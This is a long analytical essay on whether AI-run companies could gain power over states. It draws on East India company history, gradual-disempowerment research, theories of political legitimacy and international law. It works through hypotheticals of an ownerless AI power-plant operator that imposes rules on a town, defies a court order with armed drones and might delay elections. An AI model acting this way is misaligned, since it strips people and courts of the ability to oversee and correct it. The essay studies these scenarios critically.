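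The plant operator cannot move its turbines, but it could move its computing work and spend its profits elsewhere. Duck of Minerva's *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016) points out that regulators as well as businesses can shape the rules of globalisation, and so how easily a company can leave. In 2021, for example, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, which makes moving abroad to avoid tax less profitable.

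### Lobbying and private force

Lobbying requires a plan to influence someone, as when Harari's imagined AI donor pays politicians to give AI systems more rights. The Dutch case suggests that lobbying works best when officials already fear losing something. The four multinationals asked for the same tax cut for a decade and came closest to getting it when Unilever was choosing where to put its headquarters.

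Private force is probably the least useful route for the operator of a single plant. Srivastava and Bullock note that Mexican drug cartels have used malware against journalists, and that Hezbollah and Boko Haram have attacked states' computers. They also expect private security contractors to use autonomous weapons with less accountability than a government would have. The plant operator could legally hire human guards, but they may refuse to fight the police. Armed drones might not refuse, but a few of them would not hold off an army for long. Companies that defeated armies had armies of their own, which a state had authorised them to raise.

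### The East India companies

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade with Asia for 15 years. The Dutch parliament chartered a rival in 1602 for 21 years. Investors put about 6.4 million guilders into the Dutch company, whose charter let it build forts, recruit soldiers and make treaties in Asia. In 1619 it captured the port of Jayakarta, now Jakarta, and built its headquarters there. Two years later it conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants.

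The English company acquired territory more slowly. A charter of 1661 allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. In 1757 its troops, commanded by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to at least 20 million people. Clive expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, more than Britain's regular army.

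Britain's government came to depend on the company as well. From 1767 the company owed the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a reason to tolerate its conquests. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in London, the company could not pay its debts and asked for a rescue. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return limited its dividends and reorganised its government in India. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether from 1834. In 1858, after a large rebellion, the Crown took over its territory, taxes and army. The company closed in 1874.

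The Dutch state acted faster once it decided to. Revolutionaries who took power in 1795 replaced the Dutch East India Company's directors with a state committee in 1796, took over its debts of well over 100 million guilders, and let its charter expire at the end of 1799.

Both states took control when the companies had run out of money. An AI-run company that needed a rescue would give a government a similar opening, while a profitable one might not. It also took Britain 85 years to get from its first serious controls to a full takeover, even though it could exert pressure on the company in ways that would fail against an AI system without owners:

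- Shareholders wanted dividends and could vote directors out. The ownerless plant operator has no shareholders.
- The company's officers had families and estates in Britain, so Parliament could punish them. It sent one governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London in 1695 during a bribery inquiry. It later tried Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal, for seven years before acquitting him. An AI system has no estate to lose.
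- The company needed its home state to renew its charter and send the navy. The nearest thing the plant operator has to a charter is its operating permit, and no navy protects it.

The modern state has the advantage of being nearby, though. A letter from London to Calcutta could take six months, so the company's directors often learned of a war after their officers had started it. The plant operator is on the edge of a city whose government can watch it every day.

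### Does an AI system's power come from law?

The East India companies held their armies under legal charters, which legislatures could amend or end. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI will have a kind of power that does not come from law or the state. He describes two stages. In the first, which he calls venture legalism, companies use existing law and its loopholes to build AI systems quickly and make large profits. In the second, the systems make decisions that no human directs, and the law can no longer hold them to account.

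Veitch calls this second stage a-legal, a term from the philosopher Hans Lindahl. A-legal conduct doesn't fit the law's categories, so a court cannot sensibly call it legal or illegal. Veitch writes that applying the law to an autonomous AI agent would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse.

He thinks dictatorships will have as much trouble as democracies. An AI agent cannot be imprisoned, and it has none of the real loyalty to a party or nation that authoritarian governments rely on when threats are not enough.

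This argument fits an agent on a decentralised network much better than it fits the plant operator. The plant operator holds its land, contracts and bank accounts through a company, and they would be worth much less if courts stopped enforcing the company's rights to them. If the operator's AI system ignored an order to hand over the power station, a judge could easily rule that illegal. A fine might also change the system's behaviour, because the system needs money.

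Veitch is more convincing about dependence. He expects AI infrastructure to become too big to fail, as banks were in 2008, so that governments will rescue it at the public's expense. In the earlier example, officials might not enforce even a clear law against the company's misconduct, because they could not afford to lose $3.6 billion. But they would have the same problem if the company had a human owner, and spare capacity would reduce it in either case.

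### When a state stops needing its people

Citizens have influence over governments for some of the same reasons that companies do. They work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and they can refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly remove this influence without any AI system trying to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' labour, taxes and cooperation.
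2. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, including policing and administration.
3. The state can then raise its money from AI-run businesses and carry out its decisions with AI systems, so ignoring citizens costs it less.
4. The same thing happens in the economy and in culture, and each change speeds up the others. A company that no longer needs workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.

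People might keep the right to vote throughout, but their votes would influence less and less of what the government did.

The first step has some historical support. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, so governments sometimes extend rights even when they do not need people's labour.

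States that depend on oil revenue are another partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a state funded by AI companies to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it describes as having little incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money generously on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are ruled. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found large oil reserves in 1969.

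*Position* concludes that governments should pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax could make the problem worse, because a government funded mainly by it would depend on AI companies instead of workers. A law that paid the money directly to citizens would reduce this danger.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, sets out the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if people earned no wages, some would still own the companies and receive the profits, and a government could tax AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent and give the revenue to everyone else. He accepts that most people might lose influence, but expects it to pass to a small number of owners and officials. He sees little reason for those few to give up control as well, unless their AI systems were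 misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals other than the ones people wanted. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks people would have time to respond to a slow change.

His point about ownership is strong for ordinary companies, but it does not cover the ownerless plant operator, whose profits go to no human. The rule that a company without members must dissolve is therefore more politically important than it seems. Ownership also depends on the state. Someone who lives entirely on dividends is left with no income if the government stops protecting her shares, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

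*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the loss of control might begin when people have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want long before AI systems act alone.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline inside public agencies. Each visible crisis uses up money and experts, so officials hand more decisions to AI systems, until nobody is left who can check them. A city that had dismissed its power engineers would likewise be unable to check the plant operator. Sahoo estimates that human capacity would fall past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. Those figures come from a simulation of the paper's own assumptions,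 so they are not evidence of how long the decline would actually take.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the loss of control worse but none that slows it down, as if people would watch it happen without organising against it. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The American bans on AI personhood and the congressional inquiry into Delaware's plan are early signs of resistance.

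However, resistance often works because people can withhold their work or obedience. A strike costs an employer money, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. If AI systems did the work and the policing, protesters would have less to withhold. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the near future, while governments still need people. Building spare capacity and keeping engineers who know how to run the plant would also be cheapest then.

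## Could an AI system have legitimate authority?

Officials may give way to an AI system because they fear a blackout, but fear doesn't give anyone a duty to obey. The case for such a duty is stronger if the AI system governs well.

Suppose the ownerless plant operator supplies a town of 20,000 people and has gradually begun to set rules as conditions of supply. Households may not charge cars between five and eight on winter evenings, and nobody may park on the road that the fuel lorries use. Anyone who breaks either rule loses power for a day. The town still has an elected council, but residents mostly follow the AI system's rules instead. They also agree to measure the results by bills, blackouts and road deaths. All three have fallen, which the council never achieved.

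Residents have good reasons to follow many of these rules anyway. A car that blocks the lorries could leave the hospital without power, so its owner should move it whether or not there is a rule. A duty to obey goes further by requiring a resident to follow a rule because the AI system issued it, even if she thinks the rule is mistaken and nobody would catch her breaking it.

Residents would owe any such duty to the company's board in the supervised version, but to the AI system itself in the ownerless version, because nobody directs that system.

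### Consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that people are "by nature, all free, equal, and independent", so nobody can be subject to another's political power without consenting to it. Once people have agreed to form a community, the majority decides for all of them, and they can set up whatever form of government they think fit. The consent condition does not require the ruler to be human. If the residents had freely agreed to let the AI system make the town's rules, it would have a better claim to rule by consent than most governments have.

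In fact they have only signed electricity contracts. A defender of the AI system could appeal to tacit consent. Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws while doing so. Staying connected to the grid might likewise count as consent.

David Hume attacked this idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages can't freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could only leave by jumping into the sea. A household with only one possible electricity supplier is in much the same position in winter, when it can't easily go without power.

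The American philosopher A. John Simmons later set out when silence counts as consent, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). People must know that they are being asked to agree, and they must have time to refuse, an easy way to do so and no terrible consequences if they do. The plant operator could meet these conditions more easily than a state can, by sending every household a form and letting those who refused buy electricity elsewhere on similar terms. Even then, Locke's tacit consent would bind a household only while it received the benefit, so one that put up solar panels and disconnected would owe the AI system nothing.

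These objections apply to the council too, since few residents have consented to its authority. Simmons concluded that most people have no general duty to obey their governments. If he is right, residents have no duty to obey the AI system, but consent gives them no reason to prefer the council.

### Better results

Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that expertise is a tempting substitute for missing consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory that probably favours the plant operator most. His "service conception" holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Under its main test, the normal justification thesis, you have authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following your orders than by deciding for herself.

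For example, suppose that all the residents want to avoid overloading the grid. On their own, they charge their cars at a safe time on 70 winter evenings out of 100. When they follow the AI system, they do so on 95. On Raz's test, the system has authority over them about charging, but not over an electrician who would choose a safe time on 97 evenings by herself. Raz accepted that authority varies in this way by person and by subject, so being good at managing electricity would not entitle the AI system to decide what the school teaches.

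In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz returned to what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He added the condition that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. This condition rules out orders about whom to marry and, some people would say, about how a town governs itself. It probably does not rule out orders about when to charge a car.

An AI system could pass Raz's test even if nobody understood its reasoning, because residents need only judge its record. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a system far more capable than the people it governs would threaten their ability to judge even its record. Residents can count blackouts, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the AI system was wearing out the turbines to keep this year's bills low.

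Darwall (2011) raises a different objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, which is that good results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose your neighbour is a superb dietitian and you would live longer if you did everything she said. You might be foolish to ignore her, but she still has no right to order you to eat what she recommends. Raz's defenders can answer that the residents of a town, unlike a person choosing a diet, have to coordinate. If everyone decides separately when to draw power, the grid may fail even if each person is sensible. The need to coordinate is a good reason to have one set of rules, but it doesn't settle who should write them.

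David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he holds in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that rulers must be able to justify their authority in terms that no reasonable citizen could reject. A citizen's objection can be reasonable even if it is mistaken, but it is unreasonable for her to object that the arrangement doesn't make her king.

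Estlund was arguing against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may know more, but they may also share biases of race or class that cancel out the advantage, and other citizens can reasonably object on that ground. Citizens can object to an AI system for the same reason, because its training may have left it with a bias that they could not detect by looking at their bills or at how often the power fails.

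The town is a difficult case for Estlund, though, because its residents agree that the AI system does better on everything they measure. Any objection would have to be about effects it might have on things they don't measure, such as the town's ability to manage without it. Mulligan argues more broadly that Estlund's standard would also defeat democracy, since no arrangement is beyond all reasonable objection. A defender of Estlund could reply that giving everyone an equal vote needs less justification, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser.

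Estlund also discusses Aristotle, who thought that several good judges usually decide better together than the best of them does alone. Aristotle made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would achieve nothing, and thought such a person should rule. A future AI system might fit that exception better than any human ruler has. The plant operator probably wouldn't, since the residents have information it needs, including how much a cold evening matters to them.

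### An equal say

Democratic theories give the residents a reason to prefer the council even when it governs worse. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see. Citizens disagree about what is good for their town, and each person's judgment tends to favour their own interests. Giving everyone an equal vote publicly respects them all despite this, so someone who ignores a fair vote puts their own judgment above their neighbours'.

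An AI system could give every resident's interests equal weight, but that would not give any of them a say. Rost also applies Christiano's condition to very capable systems and concludes that even if such a system treated citizens as equals, they might not be able to tell.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what power is for, how the powerful use it and who holds it. He thinks much work on AI safety answers only the first question. Even a perfectly benevolent AI system might fall short on the other two, and he considers it extremely unlikely that any such system could have proper authority. He would rather prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems than try to make them benevolent.

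Philosophers such as Richard Arneson hold that results are what justify political power. If the AI system's rules save ten lives a year, a vote to restore the council's rules would lead to ten more deaths a year, and the desire for an equal say would be hard to defend to the families of those who died. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, answers that good outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, concedes more, accepting that a good enough end could justify undemocratic power, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve something comparable.

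A town council could usually ask an AI system for advice and adopt the rules itself. This would lose some of the benefit of letting the system make the rules, because councillors would sometimes delay or reject good advice. But the council would keep the authority, just as Albania's government kept the powers of its AI minister.

The residents might instead vote to let the AI system make the rules directly. Democracies already delegate decisions to unelected bodies, such as central banks, and legislators can watch them and take the powers back. Rost warns that a very capable AI system could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislators much better than they understood it. The ownerless plant operator obeys the courts, so the council could cancel its rule-making powers even though no human can replace it. But the council might not dare to, because the town would still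 depend on the operator for electricity.

That dependence matters a great deal to Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements drawn from theories like these and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting what the system decides and by preparing for its breakdown. The other two are that citizens could not follow the system's reasons and could never escape its power over them, and Rost thinks these need new political theory. The plant operator is a milder case because a court can still stop it.

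### Protecting rights

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) and a later book, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a body may rule if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, and respects those rights while doing so. An AI system could do both. But Buchanan also rules out usurpers, who wrongly displace a legitimate government, and requires democratic authorisation where the institutions for it exist. The plant operator would probably fail both of these further conditions while the town had a working council.

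Suppose, however, that a flood destroys the town and its council scatters. The AI system shares out water and electricity fairly, and no other body can do so. On Buchanan's account, it might rule legitimately until the town could hold elections. This seems the most plausible case for legitimate rule by an AI system, although recognition by other states is a separate question. The danger is that the AI system would also decide when elections had become possible, and could delay them, as temporary rulers often do.

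Even then, the residents might not have a duty to obey. Buchanan distinguishes the right to enforce rules from the right to be obeyed. The AI system could be justified in cutting off water to a household that took more than its share, but a resident who quietly ignored a pointless rule would not wrong the system.

### Reasons, authors and appeals

Residents need some way to check that whoever makes the rules is entitled to make them. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The draw did select her, but she can't prove it. Lazar concludes that she has no authority over you, because authority depends partly on people being able to know that it exists. A text message telling you not to charge your car tonight has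 the same defect if you can't find out who authorised it.

Lazar thinks publicity can be satisfied without explaining every decision, as long as the system as a whole is explained well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge it. The plant operator could publish its rules and its records of enforcement. But Lazar also requires the public's understanding to be justified, and a fluent explanation may make people feel they understand a decision without describing what actually produced it.

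Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, recommends similar practices for a different purpose. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is concerned with whether people accept power as rightful, and argues that accurate or safe AI does not guarantee this. He sets out three principles:

- Integration: institutions that the public already recognises should make the rules.
- Familiarity: people should receive the rules, and the reasons for them, in a form they can understand and use.
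- Contestation: someone impartial should be able to review a decision and put it right.

The plant operator could manage much of the second and third by itself. It could keep a plain-language rulebook with every change marked, explain in writing to each household why it was disconnected, and give an outside tribunal access to its logs and the power to restore supply. Abiri warns that if appeals never change anything, people only learn that the process is a performance.

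Integration is harder, because a company cannot make itself a public institution. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes reasons. Such procedures can make moderation fairer, but they don't justify Meta having so much control over public debate. Similarly, even an excellent tribunal would not justify letting the plant operator write the town's parking rules. To justify that, the council would have to debate the rulebook in public, adopt it and keep the power to amend it.

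### Would people accept it?

The German sociologist Max Weber studied why people believe a ruler is legitimate, not whether they are right. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that people may obey because their ancestors did, because they are devoted to an extraordinary leader, or because they trust properly made rules and the officials who apply them. The plant operator would most easily appeal to the third ground, since it could apply the same rules to everyone without anger or favouritism. After 50 years, people might also obey it out of tradition.

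Rulers do not gain a right to rule just because people believe they have one. Many people once sincerely believed that God had appointed their king. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the political theorist David Beetham, who thought power was legitimate if its holders could justify it in terms of people's beliefs, not simply because people believed it was legitimate. The difference matters because a persuasive AI system might win residents' approval without meeting their standards.

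Most Americans currently want AI systems to have a lower status than the plant operator's. In the June 2026 poll mentioned earlier, which Noble Predictive Insights conducted for the news service The Center Square, 77 per cent of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool. Brakel does not give the poll's sample size, but this probably matters little with such a large majority. The question was about status rather than authority, so someone could call AI a tool and still be happy for it to set parking rules.

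In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. About 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour, while about 60 per cent of the Americans were against. The answers partly reflect how people feel about politicians, since the proposal would reduce the number of them. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so many respondents had little experience of capable AI systems.

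Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich reported an experiment in 2020 that compared human and AI decision-makers more directly. In it, 572 people from a German online panel read about different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Respondents considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians had an AI system's help. They tended to see decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate. These preferences fit the arrangement in which the council takes advice and makes the rules itself.

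People also seem to mind AI decisions less when the task looks technical. In an online experiment published in 2018, Min Kyung Lee asked more than 200 people about decisions by managers and by algorithms. Participants found both about equally fair for tasks such as scheduling work, but found algorithms less fair for hiring and judging employees' performance. The town's residents might therefore accept a charging timetable from the AI system more readily than its decision to punish a neighbour.

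An orderly set of rules could win some acceptance even without democracy. Abiri describes research in China in which legal form alone made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

All these studies were about other decisions or imaginary rulers, so they are weak evidence about people who have lived under an AI system for years. A referendum in the town would be better evidence of what residents believe. The referendum could also help give the AI system a right to make rules, provided the residents could vote again later and had another source of electricity if they changed their minds.

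## How would international law classify an AI system that defied a state?

International law has no category for an AI system that takes orders from nobody. Suppose a power station operator's AI system ignores a court order to hand over the station, sends armed drones to guard the gates and offers to negotiate with foreign governments. Most lawyers would probably still classify the system as an object and its owner as an ordinary company that is breaking the law. If serious fighting followed, the rules on rebel groups might start to apply, but the system would still be far from being a state.

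### Is it a state?

The standard test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American countries. A state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

The AI system would not meet the population criterion for statehood, because nobody lives at the plant. The site's small size would not rule out statehood, since Vatican City is a state and covers less than half a square kilometre. The system also governs the site in the sense that nobody else's orders are followed there. It could talk to foreign governments, but lawyers usually take the fourth criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, to mean legal independence, and the site still belongs to the surrounding state.

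A court in Cologne considered a similar claim in 1978. A German man argued that he had lost his German nationality by becoming a citizen of Sealand, a former British anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea whose occupants had declared it a country. The court held that a man-made platform was not territory, and that Sealand's citizens were not a people because they shared only business and tax affairs, not a lasting communal life. Thousands of copies of one AI system would presumably fail the test of communal life too. From 2000 a company ran a data centre on Sealand, but no state recognised the platform as a result.

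If the system took over the whole city, it would have a population to govern, but that might still not make it a state. Islamic State ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria and collected taxes from them, yet no state recognised it. Lawyers disagree about whether statehood depends on recognition. The declaratory view, which the Montevideo Convention adopts, is that a state exists once it meets the criteria, while the constitutive view is that it becomes a state only when others recognise it. Rhodesia's white minority government controlled a territory and a population when it declared independence in 1965, but no state recognised it, and the UN Security Council called on states not to do so. Governments would have at least as much reason not to recognise an AI system that had taken a city from one of them.

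### Is it an armed group?

A rebel group can have duties under international law without being a state. The test for when it does comes from a 1995 ruling in the case of Duško Tadić. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict inside a state requires "protracted armed violence" involving at least one organised armed group. Judges now ask how intense the violence is and how well organised the group is.

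To decide whether violence is intense enough to count as an armed conflict, tribunals look at the number and length of the clashes, the weapons, the casualties and whether the government has sent in its army. An AI system that only ignored a court order would not meet this test because it would have used no violence, and a drone that fired at police one afternoon would normally be a police matter. But the fighting need not last long. In 1997 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that a battle of about 30 hours at La Tablada, an Argentine army barracks, was an armed conflict.

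To decide whether an armed group is organised, judges look for a command structure, a headquarters, a supply of weapons, and the ability to plan operations and negotiate as a unit. An AI system could meet these criteria better than many rebel groups. It is less clear whether the system would count as a group. No court has had to decide whether an armed group can exist without human members, and a single program controlling a hundred drones looks more like a weapon than an army. One argument for counting it is that the Geneva Conventions oblige each party to such a conflict to spare prisoners and the wounded, and an AI system that takes prisoners should not escape that duty merely because it has no soldiers. If the system hired fifty armed guards, the question would mostly be settled, because the group would then include people.

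Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024) take the comparison with rebels much further in *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and Failed States*. They imagine an AI system that controls territory as the Taliban did, and argue that AI could turn every state into a failed one, as they believe Covid-19 did. That overstates the danger, since governments kept collecting taxes and running courts throughout the pandemic. Their legal precedent is more useful. In 2002 the Security Council held a Congolese rebel group responsible, as the de facto authority, for ending killings in the areas it controlled. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab expect the law to need a similar approach to AI eventually, though they accept that treating AI as an international actor now may be premature. One of their reasons is that a state, a company or a person is always behind an AI system, but nobody is behind the plant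 operator in the example of defiance.

Even if a court accepted the comparison, the AI system would gain little. The same Geneva rules provide that applying them does not change the legal status of the parties, so a government can fight under those rules without recognising the rebels.

### Is it a company or a new kind of international person?

The company that owns the plant has some international rights and hardly any duties. Companies can take property disputes to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2014 ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Investment treaties often let foreign companies take a government to arbitration for seizing their assets. But companies are generally not bound by international law, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out, and the UN's principles on business and human rights are only guidance.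 The International Criminal Court can try only human beings. The East India companies waged war and signed treaties, but they did so under powers granted by a state.

The AI system itself has no such rights. *The Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (Talimonchik, 2021) suggests two ways it could get them, both modelled on companies and both requiring states to act. States could make AI systems legal persons under their own laws until the practice became international custom, or they could agree on a status through international organisations.

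International law has accepted a new kind of legal person before. After gunmen killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the UN asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether it could claim compensation as a state could. The court said yes, because the UN could not do its job without that capacity. But states had created the UN and given it that job, whereas an AI system that had seized a power station would be asking states for recognition after defying one of them.

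State practice also gives little support to Talimonchik's first route, since no country has made an AI system a legal person and several American states forbid it. Chesterman expects, however, that if one country gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it, much as they recognise each other's companies. He suggests an international charter to stop countries from granting or refusing this status in ways that make the law inconsistent. He also doubts that any of these categories could be used to govern a superintelligent system, because licences and penalties work only on those a state can force to obey.

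### Is it a weapon?

Classifying the system as a weapon or a tool fits existing law best, though not perfectly. *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?* (Antunes, 2023) distinguishes operational autonomy, which is having the means to act, such as weapons and information, from functional autonomy, which is the freedom to decide how to use them. The Contras, rebels whom the United States armed in Nicaragua in the 1980s, had functional but not operational autonomy. Antunes thinks the reverse is true of AI weapons, because they can act without further orders but their programming fixes their choices. He would therefore call them automatic, not autonomous.

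That description suits a missile defence system, but the AI agents in the business tests described earlier chose their own products and behaved in ways nobody had specified. The plant operator's AI system seems to have both kinds of autonomy. It might still be an object in law, as a landmine is, even though nobody chooses whom a landmine kills.

Antunes also explains why an AI system fits poorly among the fighters. The law of war relies on commanders to control their troops and holds them responsible for what the troops do. An officer who deploys an AI weapon may have no control over its individual choices, and the plant operator's system has no commanding officer.

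### When does a state answer for the system?

If the law treats the system as an object, its victims will look for a state to hold responsible. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct only if it is linked to that conduct in one of a few specific ways.

| Link to the state | Article | Example |
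|---|---|---|
| State organ | 4 | The army runs the AI system as part of its forces |
| Delegated public power | 5 | A law lets the system decide which districts lose electricity |
| Instructions, direction or control | 8 | A spy agency directs the system to cut off a neighbouring country |
| Later adoption | 11 | The government endorses the cut-off as its own act |

Licensing a power station does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the licensed company does. But a state remains responsible for its own organs, and for companies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed that authority. A government that had given the plant operator power over rationing could therefore be responsible for power cuts it had forbidden.

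Control is the hardest link to prove. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for the Contras' abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that even paying and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning an operation were not enough. In the Tadić case in 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges used a looser test called "overall control", under which helping to organise and plan a group's military activity can suffice. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) prefers the looser test for AI because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. That is a good argument for changing the law, but the ICJ rejected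 overall control in 2007, so a state that sued there would have to meet the stricter test.

#### What if nobody controls the system at all?

Scholars disagree about whether a state is responsible for a fully autonomous system that it has deployed. Rohit Gupta sets out the dispute in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024). Bérénice Boutin attributes a weapon's acts to the state through the commander who decided to use it, but makes an exception when a fully autonomous weapon exceeds its mandate, because its acts are then too weakly linked to the commander's decision. Paola Gaeta thinks the decision to deploy the weapon is enough even then. Jaemin Lee argues that the answer depends on what AI turns out to be, and that an AI system to which a state delegated authority might itself count as a state organ. Magdalena Pacholska similarly proposes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and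 the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that fully autonomous weapons be treated as agents of the state.

Gupta disagrees with both sides. He writes that attribution does not depend on causation, so a weak causal link is no reason to excuse the state. But he thinks the articles assume a human being behind every organ or group, so Lee's and Pacholska's solutions would be proposals for new law.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, both from October 2026, treat the military case as much simpler. Both start from the army's status as an organ of the state, so the actions of whatever the army fields count as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the final act. This seems right, because a state that lays a minefield is still responsible for it years later, and it would be strange if a state could reduce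 its responsibility by choosing a weapon it understood less well.

None of this settles the plant operator's case, because no state deployed the operator's AI system. *Treaty-Following AI* calls the result a responsibility gap, since the system is not a legal person and its acts are not attributable to any state.

#### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop others, because it may not knowingly let them use its territory to violate other states' rights. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible, even though nobody had proved who laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

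The same idea covers private factories. In the 1930s and 1940s, arbitrators made Canada pay for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had done to farms and forests in the United States.

Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, not success, so Gupta expects governments to argue that they did their best or could not foresee what an opaque system would do. Either excuse might work for the first incident, but it would be weak once a neighbouring state had complained and sent the address of the servers. It is also somewhat unclear whether the duty covers harm done purely online, because the Commission's rules on cross-border harm refer to physical consequences. Most states that have taken a position think it does, according to a legal scholar quoted in *Treaty-Following AI*.

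### When could another state use force?

The UN Charter bans the use of force against other states, but Article 51 preserves an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Defying a court is not an armed attack, and on the usual view neither is refusing to sell electricity. When diplomats wrote the Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic pressure, but the other delegations rejected this.

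An AI system could commit something like an armed attack, for example by making a dam release its water. Nuno Marques, who teaches cybersecurity in Norway, argues that lawyers should judge such acts by their scale and effects, not by the attacker's intent. This approach suits AI systems, whose intentions may be impossible to establish, but he makes the law sound more settled than it is. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence partly because nobody had shown that Iran had aimed its mines specifically at American ships.

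Lawyers also disagree about whether the right of self-defence applies only to attacks by states. On the traditional view it does, so a country must first show that a state was behind the attack. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, points out that Israel would then have had no right of self-defence after Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, because there was no evidence that any state controlled the attack. He argues that whether an armed attack has occurred is a question of fact and does not depend on who committed it. If he is right, a state could respond to an attack by an AI system in self-defence without first settling the system's legal status.

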